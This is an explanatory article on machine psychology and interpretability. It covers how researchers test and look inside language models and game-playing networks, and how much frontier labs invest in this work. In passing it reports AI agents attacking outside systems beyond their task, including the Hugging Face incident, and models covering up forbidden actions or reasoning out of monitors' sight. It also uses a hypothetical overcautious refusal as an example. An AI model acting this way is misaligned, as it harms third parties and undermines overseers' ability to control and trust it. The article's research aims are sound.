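# Do AI developers study machine psychology? How researchers explain the decisions of neural networks

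## What machine psychology means

Machine psychology is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave and reach decisions. Most research covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but researchers have asked the same questions about programs that play chess and Go.

The public usually hears about AI progress through scores, such as games won, exams passed, or points gained on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). These scores measure how often a system succeeds, but they don't show how it arrived at its answers. A program can beat a champion even when nobody, including its developers, can explain why it chose one move over another.

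A high score can make a model seem to know more than it does. In an experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2024), which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions contained streets that could not exist.

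### From robopsychology to machine psychology

Isaac Asimov imagined the profession before there were machines for it to study. His robopsychologist Susan Calvin first appeared in the short story "Liar!" in 1941. In the stories collected as *I, Robot* (1950), she works for a robot manufacturer, and the plots are largely about finding out why a robot is behaving strangely. Asimov made her discipline part mathematics and part psychology, which roughly describes the real field. In *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, the economist Alvin Roth (2026) expects real scientists to take up her line of work soon, and adds that experiments on AI need not resemble experiments on people.

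A research programme came much later, when Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues called for a science of how intelligent machines behave in *Machine behaviour* (2019). Most of the 23 authors were academics, but three worked at Microsoft Research, Facebook AI and Google Brain. The group objected that AI systems were studied mostly by the people who had built them, who look chiefly at whether a system does its job. Benchmarks help builders improve performance, but the group thought them poorly suited to observing how a system behaves in different environments or affects the people around it. They wanted researchers to use randomised experiments and field observation as well.

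The researchers took their framework from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of its founders, asked four questions about any behaviour: what function it serves, what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, and how it evolved. Co-author Nick Obradovich said in Information Age's *It's time to study machine behaviour across disciplines, finds MIT paper* that behavioural scientists already have tools for "black box agents, such as humans and fish", and that the group wanted to try them on machine-learning models.

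By 2023, language models were the obvious candidates for psychological tests because they can read a questionnaire and fill it in. In *Machine Psychology* (2023), Thilo Hagendorff proposed "machine psychology" as the name for a new field that would treat language models as participants in experiments designed for humans. He hoped to find abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss, and he set out standards for writing prompts, since a careless prompt can produce a result by itself. In 2024 he rewrote the paper with co-authors who included researchers at Google DeepMind. The new version limits machine psychology to the study of behaviour and compares the study of a model's inner workings to neuroscience.

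In its narrow sense, machine psychology means behavioural experiments on AI systems, many of them borrowed from psychology. The broad sense adds interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Usage is not settled. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) uses its title as a third label and contrasts two outlooks in a table. Researchers with the first outlook treat an AI system as a mathematical or physical object and try to explain its internals, while those with the second treat it as an agent in a situation and try to predict and shape what it does there.

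Researchers disagree about whether to start from a system's behaviour or its internal processes. Rahwan and a co-author, writing in Nautilus' *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, argued that nobody can certify a system as ethical by reading its source code, any more than a brain scan can certify that a person is good. Friedman and Duede (2026) make a similar argument about current work on language models in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They think the methods for matching internal patterns to beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile for the questions people use them to answer, and that interpretability should start from behaviour. Their warning is reasonable when a researcher labels a pattern of numbers a "belief" on thin evidence. But two quite different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Someone who wants to know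 why a system decided as it did will eventually have to look inside it, so the broad sense of machine psychology suits that question better.

Neither sense assumes that a machine has a mind. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) counts any change in how a machine responds as a "state", whether or not the change resembles a mental state. "Decision" can likewise mean only that the system gave one output when it could have given another.

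### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula whose results depend on numbers called weights, often billions of them. Programmers write the code that defines the formula and the code that trains it, but they do not write the weights. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct word more likely. After enough rounds, the network can continue almost any text fluently. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good and bad replies to produce an assistant that answers most requests and declines some.

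Nobody wrote a rule such as "refuse if the request mentions poison", so an engineer can't find the reason for a refusal by looking it up in the code. Rahwan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the code that specifies and trains a model can be simple while the trained model is so complex that its makers struggle to interpret it.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Layers contain neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function f to the sum:

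output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are weights and b is one more learned number. The output is a single number, which other parts of the network use in turn.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input. The weights stay fixed after training, whether the input is a cake recipe or a legal question, but the network computes new activations for each input. Someone who wants to explain a particular decision therefore looks mostly at activations.

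Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that gives researchers a convenient place to look inside the model. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how the vector's contents change from layer to layer. At the first layer, it encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. The following layers add information ranging from the simple, such as the current word's part of speech, to the abstract, such as a sign that the conversation is a test. By the final layer, the vector contains what the model needs to predict the next token.

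That prediction takes one more step. The model multiplies the final vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, and gets one score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model is about to respond to a request and gives "Sure" a score of 2 and "Sorry" a score of 4. "Sorry" is then e² (about 7.4) times as likely as "Sure". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Because the pick is usually partly random, the same request can get an answer one time and a refusal the next.

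### Three kinds of evidence about one refusal

Suppose a user's program has frozen, and she asks a chatbot, "How do I kill this process?" The chatbot declines to help, even though the request is harmless and "kill" is the ordinary programming word for forcing a program to stop. Why did it refuse?

A researcher can experiment without looking inside the model by changing the request. The researcher replaces only the word "kill" with "stop" and sends each version a hundred times, because replies to the same request vary. If the model refuses 80 times with "kill" and 5 times with "stop" (the figures are invented), the word made the difference. The researcher should also try changes that ought not to matter, such as a different greeting, to check that the effect doesn't come from rewording in general.

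Researchers can gather this kind of evidence without access to the machine's insides. This is a large practical advantage because, as Rahwan and colleagues noted, companies often keep source code and model structure secret, so outsiders can observe only inputs and outputs. There is more behaviour to observe in an agent, a language model that other software lets act by running code or searching the web. Van Duijn and colleagues count an agent's intermediate steps and tool calls as behaviour too. The hundred trials cannot show how the word had its effect, because different mechanisms would produce the same counts of 80 and 5 refusals. Perhaps the network represented the request as a threat to a person. Perhaps training had left a cruder link from the word "kill" to the opening of a refusal, without any representation of harm in between.

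The user can also ask the chatbot why it refused. It might reply that it cannot help with anything that could get someone hurt. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called the chain of thought, and she could look for the reason there. Both kinds of evidence are easy to get and in plain language, but they are also model output. The model computes its explanation token by token from a conversation that now includes the refusal, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the explanation draws on whatever produced the refusal. After reviewing the experiments, van Duijn and colleagues conclude that if models have any privileged access to their own inner states, it is narrow and unreliable.

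Finally, a researcher with access to the weights can run the request again and record the activations. In the Anthropic paper, models that had been through the later, assistant stage of training showed reactions such as safety concerns in their activations while they were still processing the user's message. For the frozen program, the researcher would check whether an activation pattern previously matched to harm or violence appears at the word "kill". If it does, that supports the first of the two stories over the cruder one. Developers can do this with any of their own models, but outsiders can do it only if the company has released the weights.

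### Faithful explanations and the causal test

The chatbot's remark about someone getting hurt is a plausible explanation of the refusal, but it may not be a faithful one. A faithful explanation names the causes that produced the decision, and an explanation can be sensible, well put and sincere without doing so. People also give unfaithful explanations of their own decisions. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the classic experiments of Nisbett and Wilson (1977), whose participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably were not the causes.

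Researchers can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the decision changes as predicted. Swapping "kill" for "stop" did this with the input, and researchers can do the same with the model's internal activations. If a representation of harm produced the refusal, removing it from the activations while keeping the request the same should make the model answer. Adding it while the model processes a request for a bread recipe should make a refusal more likely. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* compares such a perturbation to an experimental lesion in an animal. An advantage of working with a model is that the researcher can undo the change perfectly and run the identical case again.

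Recording a model's activity can reveal a correlation, but that is not enough to establish a cause. Suppose a certain pattern of activity appears whenever the model refuses a request and never when it complies. The pattern might cause the refusals. It could just as well be a trace of the topic that the network computes but doesn't use to produce its answer, in which case deleting it would not affect the refusals. Van Duijn and colleagues make the same distinction when they ask whether a model has a "world model". In the weak sense, it has one if researchers can decode the state of the world from its activations. The strong sense requires, among other things, that the model uses this information.

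Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave two language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, stories in which a character holds a false belief. For example, someone moves the chocolate while he is out of the room, and he still thinks it is in the old cupboard. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations, to identify separately what the character believed and where the chocolate really was. The probes succeeded, but this showed only that the activations correlated with this information. The team then pushed the activations along the directions the probes had found, and the models' performance on such questions changed, including on kinds of task the probes had not been trained on. That is decent evidence that the models were using the information, though it comes from two fairly small models and from questions that asked about beliefs directly.

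A causal test can still mislead. Networks often have more than one route to the same output, so a model may still refuse after researchers remove a cause of the refusal. Researchers at least as often identify a false cause, because a large change to the activations can damage the model generally, and a damaged model may stop refusing only because it no longer produces sensible text. Careful experimenters therefore also try a change of the same size in an arbitrary direction to check that the model still refuses, and they test whether the model altered in the first test still answers unrelated questions normally.

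## Who studies AI decisions, and how much

Some AI developers do study the decisions of the AI they build, and they pay for experiments like these, which take researchers, computing time and access to a model's weights. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that every frontier lab (the companies building the most capable models) now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing. It is harder to say how much of this work they do, but the available figures suggest that it is small compared with capability work, the research that makes models able to do more.

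### Anthropic's "model psych" team

Anthropic's interpretability group includes a "model psych" team led by Jack Lindsey. In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, an episode of his father's podcast, Lindsey (2026) said that nobody really knows whether "psych" is short for psychology, psychiatry or psychic. If interpretability is like neuroscience, he said, his team does "maybe cognitive neuroscience or the border between cognitive neuroscience and psychology". The team's work therefore spans the narrow and broad senses of machine psychology.

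Jack Lindsey said his team is interested in what he called higher-order forms of cognition: personality traits, emotional reactions, introspection, and whether a model realises where it is and what is real. In his profile for MATS, a research mentoring programme, he wrote that the team studies the internal basis of these phenomena. If a model gave anxious answers to a questionnaire, for example, the team would try to find out what inside the network produced them. The team also helps audit Anthropic's models for signs of deception or of awareness that a situation is a test.

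Lindsey has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and he left the field partly because brains are hard to record. An experimenter can measure only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited time, and has to persuade the animal to do the task. With a language model, Lindsey can record every neuron and repeat any task as often as he likes. He told his father that researchers still don't really understand what goes on inside language models, even though they have complete access to them.

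The group has also changed its goals. For years it mainly tried to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the group had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason was a series of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also worried that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output will miss more.

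### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues described moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They wanted to work directly on problems that affect whether very powerful AI turns out well, choose those their team was best placed to solve, and check their progress against experimental results. In the same month, DeepMind released what Axios called the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. The company described the tools as a microscope and intended them partly for finding where a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal state.

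These changes affect anyone who wants a particular decision explained. A developer can sometimes detect that a model is hiding something without knowing how it reached its answer, much as a doctor can detect a fever without knowing its cause. Both teams still study how models reach decisions, but a complete account of the process is no longer their main goal. One advantage of the narrower goal is that people can check whether the teams have met it.

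OpenAI has also worked on the subject for years. Nick Cammarata co-wrote a 2020 paper that treated individual neurons as the building blocks of vision models, and in 2023 he started OpenAI's effort to automate interpretability, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. OpenAI also studies its models from the outside. In September 2026 it promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and disclosed six initial cases, Aditya Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* for Reuters. It has also measured how much a monitor can learn from a model's chain of thought, and by Lindsey's account it found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

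In July 2025, 40 researchers, including some from rival companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, jointly urged developers to put more work into understanding chains of thought. They warned that researchers could lose one of their few ways to see how advanced models reason, Beatrice Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. The appeal is evidence of concern inside all four companies, but it is little evidence of how many people each company pays to do the work.

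### Independent groups and universities

Some of the work happens outside the companies that train the leading models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has hired from both industry and academia. Cammarata now works there, and Nanda, who leads interpretability at DeepMind, has publicly criticised his claim that most neurons in a language model are readable. Thomas Fel, who studies image models, was leaving Harvard's Kempner Institute for Goodfire when he spoke to the Harvard Gazette for *'A beautiful puzzle'*. Fel prefers "glass box" to the usual "black box" because the weights and numbers are all visible, though he said researchers don't yet know what they mean.

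Outside investigators also reconstruct decisions after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators later read what the agents had written as they worked. According to Axios, one agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, so it should continue. This is machine psychology in the narrow sense, and it depends on the agent's written reasoning being a reasonably accurate account of why it acted.

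At Northeastern University, David Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared facility for research on the insides of large models. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that much of the field comes down to what information a network holds and what it uses that information for. Zhu and colleagues had to separate the same two questions in their false-belief experiments. Like Lindsey, Bau compared networks with brains. He said a neuroscientist can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of neural signals within minutes, so the hard part is making sense of them.

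Lindsey said that his team's methods would work on an open model just as they do on Claude, so university researchers can do most of this work on models with public weights. To study Claude's decisions, they depend on the developer's staff.

### How large the gap is

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which proposed several measures of its internal AI progress in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reported that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Safety work covers far more than interpretability, so the share spent on explaining decisions must be smaller, but Soni did not give that share separately.

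The 6% is a deliberately cautious estimate, because Anthropic counted projects that helped safety and capability equally as capability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng) reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company also considers the share a poor guide to total effort, since safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. A researcher might spend a month on one odd pattern of activations and use very little hardware. The figure also covers only eight days, 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures, so it is safer not to rely on it. Soni took it as safety's share of the research that AI carries out itself, while EconoTimes took it as that research's share of all research computing.

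Spending is harder to compare. Anthropic has filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. The draft does not disclose what the company spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, although a prospectus has to include audited accounts. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. It estimated that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

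Applying the 6% to that estimate gives roughly $360 million for safety and $5.6 billion for everything else. These figures indicate only the likely scale. The larger sum includes employees' everyday use of Claude, and the sample week in July fell after the half-year ended. Anthropic also runs its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides that pool.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions "tens of millions of dollars" going into interpretability after a breakthrough in 2023. This is a commentator's passing estimate, and it is unclear whose money it includes or what period it covers. Comparing it with Anthropic's billions would not give a meaningful ratio, because it covers investment in a whole field, while Anthropic's figure is one company's computing bill. Goodfire's valuation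 of $1.25 billion in February 2026 reflects what investors think the company may earn, not how much research it has paid for.

Interpretability looks like a larger share of the work when measured by publications. On its research site, Anthropic lists 35 posts under interpretability, compared with 50 for alignment (work on making models behave as intended), 38 for the team that stress-tests its models and 30 for engineering. Interpretability accounts for about 15% of the 231 posts across the seven teams listed. But the count doesn't measure effort, since a short note counts as much as a year's project. The seven teams also don't include the group that trains Claude, whose methods would be valuable to competitors. If a company publishes most of its interpretability work and keeps most of its training work secret, interpretability will make up a far larger share of its publications than of its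 budget.

Staff numbers might settle some of this, but the companies disclose little. Eight people signed the DeepMind post, which suggests a team of at least about that size. Lindsey guessed that Anthropic as a whole had grown roughly tenfold in his two years there, but gave no number for his own team.

None of these figures is an audited measure of how much work goes into explaining AI decisions. Anthropic's 6% is the company's own estimate. It plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor this kind of measurement from inside, and if they publish their findings, outsiders will have more reliable evidence. For now, the evidence supports a large gap at Anthropic but doesn't establish its exact size, and there is little basis for assuming the same percentage at OpenAI or Google.

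### Why capability gets more

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs to keep releasing them to stay competitive. It also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A research director who moves people from training to interpretability therefore takes a known commercial risk for a benefit that is hard to forecast.

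Capability is also easier to measure. If a new model solves 80 problems out of 100 and the old one solved 60, developers can tell which is better. They have no comparable answer key for an explanation. Astral Codex Ten recounts that when different teams mapped the concepts inside the same model, they got different results. Cammarata and Nanda's argument over how many neurons are readable stems from the same problem. Part of Nanda's objection is that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and they need to agree on a definition before they can settle the number.

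Researchers can test a single explanation causally. They can also hide a flaw in a model and see whether an interpretability team finds it. But finding one hidden flaw doesn't measure what fraction of a model's decisions anyone can now explain.

Understanding a model can also improve the product, which should narrow the gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical jobs because nobody can fully limit its behaviour. He thinks looking inside models might also let developers systematically block all "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to reveal what it should withhold. Developers now find each one by trial. A Fortune profile of Amodei covered the commercial side under the heading "Safety leads to sales". The Federation of American Scientists made a related case to the US government in *Accelerating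 AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. It cited a national commission's 2021 warning that leaders will not adopt AI systems they see as unreliable, and operators will not trust them.

The argument is sound but incomplete. A bank wants to buy a system that rarely makes expensive mistakes, and ordinary testing can often provide enough evidence of that without explaining the system's decisions. Interpretability is worth including in the product when it catches something that tests miss, or catches it more cheaply. Its record there is mixed. Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to use maps of a model's concepts for practical jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

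If interpretability starts to pay for itself, Anthropic's figure may not show it, because a project that makes Claude safer and more useful in equal measure counts as capability work. Some work on understanding models may already be counted that way.

### Is understanding falling behind?

In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the computer scientist Robert West argued that human understanding of AI is falling behind AI itself. One of their concerns, TechRadar reported, is that AI agents that mostly communicate with one another could drift away from the language and reasoning patterns familiar to people. The agents' behaviour would remain internally coherent but become increasingly hard for observers to interpret, a condition Horvitz and West call "interactional opacity". They want researchers to study these groups of agents closely and to encourage forms of communication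 that people can follow. They also called for benchmarks that could begin to measure how well people understand AI, as existing benchmarks measure its capabilities.

The news site Transformer reported in *The AI slowdown is coming* that over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement warning that capability may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories included senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They know the systems better than almost anyone, but their statement is a judgement about risk and doesn't measure the gap between capability and understanding.

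The Hugging Face attack fits the worry, but not because of the drift that Horvitz and West describe. The agent that decided to carry on because its peers were doing so wrote this in plain English, but the investigators had far more evidence than they had time to read. Axios reports that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

As the investigators' solution suggests, capable models can do some of the studying, which is the best reason for optimism. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents ran a safety research project from start to finish, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents took 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing to close 97% of the performance gap they had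 been set. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. If agents could do the same for interpretability, a small team could study many more decisions than its members could alone.

That "if" calls for caution, because the demonstration came from the company that sells the model, and it was in safety research rather than interpretability. The project also had a score to improve, so the agents could tell whether an idea had worked. There is usually no such score for explaining a decision, and an agent that can't check its work can produce plausible explanations very quickly. A benchmark like the one Horvitz and West want might help, as long as it rewards faithful explanations.

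People making models more capable can use the same help. By Anthropic's measurements, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude also did the rating, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. If most of that work is capability work, automation could speed up both kinds of research and leave the gap between them as wide as before.

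Automated systems already select which AI behaviour people review. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further checks every week, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

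## What game-playing networks taught

Before most AI research turned to language models, researchers often studied machine decisions in games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Some of the studies that followed are now old and used networks that are small by today's standards. But because a game has fixed rules, researchers can check an explanation of a move much more strictly than an explanation of why a chatbot refused a request.

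### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves. For any position s, its neural network computes two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then tests the network's suggestions by simulating possible lines of play. In each simulation, it favours moves that the network rates highly, that the program has seldom tried, and that have led to good positions so far. At the end of the line, the network evaluates the new position, and the program includes this value in a running average for each move along the way. In training, the program ran 800 simulations for every move (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play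 with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). In a match, it plays the move it has tried most often in its simulations.

Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 40% and a bishop move 5% (the figures are invented). The search tries mostly the knight move at first, but it finds strong replies that lower the move's average value from 0.3 to −0.1. The bishop move keeps an average of 0.2, so the search tries it more and more often. If the bishop move gets 600 of the 800 simulations, AlphaZero plays it.

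A developer can read all these numbers afterwards. They give a faithful but limited explanation of the move, because the program's code picks it from the counts. When a chatbot refuses a request and gives a reason, no code makes the refusal depend on that reason in the same way.

The numbers are only a limited explanation, though, because so much depends on the network. In chess, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, then a leading conventional program, searched 70 million. AlphaZero still lost none of their 100 games. Unlike AlphaZero, Stockfish had a list, written by its programmers, of what to look for in a position, such as king safety or the "bishop pair" (still having both bishops). Each item had its own weight, so anyone could look up how much king safety had added to an evaluation.

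Its network gets its numbers from training, which adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network when its estimate v differs from the game's actual result z. The second pulls its probability for each move a towards πₐ, the probability that the search gave that move. The last term, in which c is a constant, keeps the weights from growing too large. In a sense, every number the network produces is explained by the fact that its weights were adjusted to reduce this error over 44 million games of chess. But that explanation applies equally to every move, so it doesn't help explain a particular one.

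### What the record of move 37 explains

AlphaGo's most famous decision came in the second game against Lee. One commentator called its 37th move very strange, another thought it was a mistake, and Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game. According to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a report from the match, David Silver, who led the team that built the program, understood the move no better than the spectators did during the game. Afterwards he looked up the program's calculations in the control room.

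AlphaGo had first learned from games between human experts, so it could estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. It played the move anyway because its search and its estimates of the outcome favoured it. This rules out the explanations that AlphaGo was imitating an expert or picked the move by accident.

The record doesn't show what made the move good. The figure of 1 in 10,000 measures only how unusual the move was, and Google gave the same figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost. The program's estimate of its chances is more relevant, but it doesn't include reasons either. In DeepMind's *Challenge Match* commentary on the fifth game, for example, AlphaGo's win rate is 56% after White's 26th move. A Go student would want to know which stones were weak, or which part of the board White now controlled.

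Silver said that AlphaGo had discovered the move "through its own process of introspection and analysis". "Analysis" is fair, but "introspection" overstates what the program did, because it examined possible continuations of the game and had no procedure for examining its own networks.

Much of AlphaGo's skill was in its neural networks. Silver (2016) reported that without look-ahead search, the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games. To explain why AlphaGo rated one position above another, researchers would have had to experiment on the networks or look inside them.

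### Psychology tests for game-playing agents

DeepMind researchers ran psychological experiments on game-playing agents. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) presented a virtual psychology laboratory inside a 3D video game, five years before Hagendorff proposed machine psychology as a field. The agent stands in front of a simulated screen and answers by looking at things on it. The team built the laboratory because a good score in a complicated game can come from several abilities, while a laboratory task can isolate one.

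In one experiment, the researchers trained an agent called UNREAL to look at a letter "E". It learned faster when the letter was large than when it was small. They then showed it two objects and gave it 2 points for choosing the left one and 1 point for the right. When the objects were the same size, UNREAL tended to learn to choose the left one. When the right one was larger, it tended to learn to choose that one, even though it earned half as many points.

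Leibo and colleagues thought the cause was a common shortcut in the design of image networks. These networks use the same weights at every spot in the image and add up the training signal from all the spots, so a larger object produces a larger adjustment to the weights. If so, an agent should do better when the object it looks at takes up more of its view. The team gave UNREAL a crude version of the fovea, the sharp centre of the human eye. This version kept more pixels from the middle of the image than from the edges, and UNREAL's scores improved on all eight laser-tag games they tried.

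So a psychological experiment helped engineers improve a system. The improvement doesn't quite prove the explanation, since the artificial fovea also gave the agent finer detail. The study's comparisons with human vision are weaker, because the only human subject was one of the authors.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero, and new ones

Other researchers at DeepMind and Google looked inside AlphaZero's network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik co-authored. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues began with the worry that if strong networks represented nothing that resembled a human concept, people would struggle to understand even a faithful account of their decisions.

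The team trained probes to detect a broad range of human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. They repeated this across layers and stages of training to plot when and where each concept appeared. The bishop pair, for example, was clearest late in training and in the middle to late layers, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a later chess study. AlphaZero had never trained on human games, so it had not learned the concept from people. Researchers can't easily rule that out for a language model, which learns from human writing.

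This kind of probe can find only the concepts someone thinks to look for, and AlphaZero might also use concepts that no player has. Schut and colleagues searched for such concepts in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in PNAS). They used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, and extracted candidate concepts from its activations without naming them in advance. They kept a candidate only if another AI agent could learn it and a mathematical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games indicated that it was new.

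Finally, four of the world's top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and their performance improved. This test was demanding because the players had to use what the researchers had found. But with only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice. And because the grandmasters learned from examples, they may have learned to find certain kinds of moves without being able to say why they work.

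### The board inside Othello-GPT

Finding a concept with a probe doesn't establish that the network uses it. The best-known attempt to show that a network does use such a concept involved Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any of their opponent's discs they trap in a line. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so working out which moves are legal requires knowing where the discs are.

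In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to make legal moves almost every time. It could have done this by memorising common sequences or by keeping track of the board.

The researchers trained 64 probes, each to classify one square as black, white or blank. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights was wrong 26.2% of the time. The researchers then edited Othello-GPT's activations so that the probes' output matched a different board, and Othello-GPT predicted moves that were legal on that board.

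However, simple linear probes, which only multiply activations by fixed weights and add up the results, did little better than chance. The successful probes were themselves small neural networks. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, this means the probe might have computed the board position when the model had not.

Nanda and colleagues solved this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by training their probes to predict instead whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). By the fourth layer, linear probes could identify the state of the board with high accuracy in tests on 1,000 games that they had not trained on. Editing the activations along the directions the probes had found also changed the predicted moves.

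Some arithmetic shows why the labels mattered. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The colour of a disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it fails to find the colour even when the network represents both numbers well. The labels "mine" and "yours" are useful to the network because they let the same rule determine the legal moves for both players.

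The researchers who looked for black and white discs described the board in a way that is natural to people but didn't match how the network represented it. With a chatbot, nobody knows in advance which description will match, so a failed probe may mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong concept.

The Othello result has held up in later work. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* repeated the test in 2025 with several other language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and claimed more direct evidence for the hypothesis. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its representation of the board, then using that to predict legal moves. It also searches for individual neurons that follow readable rules, which would bring the explanation closer to the model's actual computation.

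### Planning inside the network

AlphaZero looks ahead because programmers gave it a search algorithm. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues asked whether a network can also learn to look ahead by itself. They studied how the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program of the same type as AlphaZero, chooses moves when the search is turned off.

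The researchers picked tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves. Then they used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a different run. If this makes the network much less likely to choose the right move, the original activations mattered. The replacements with the largest effects tended to be on squares where pieces would land later in the correct line, so the network was using information about future moves to choose its next one.

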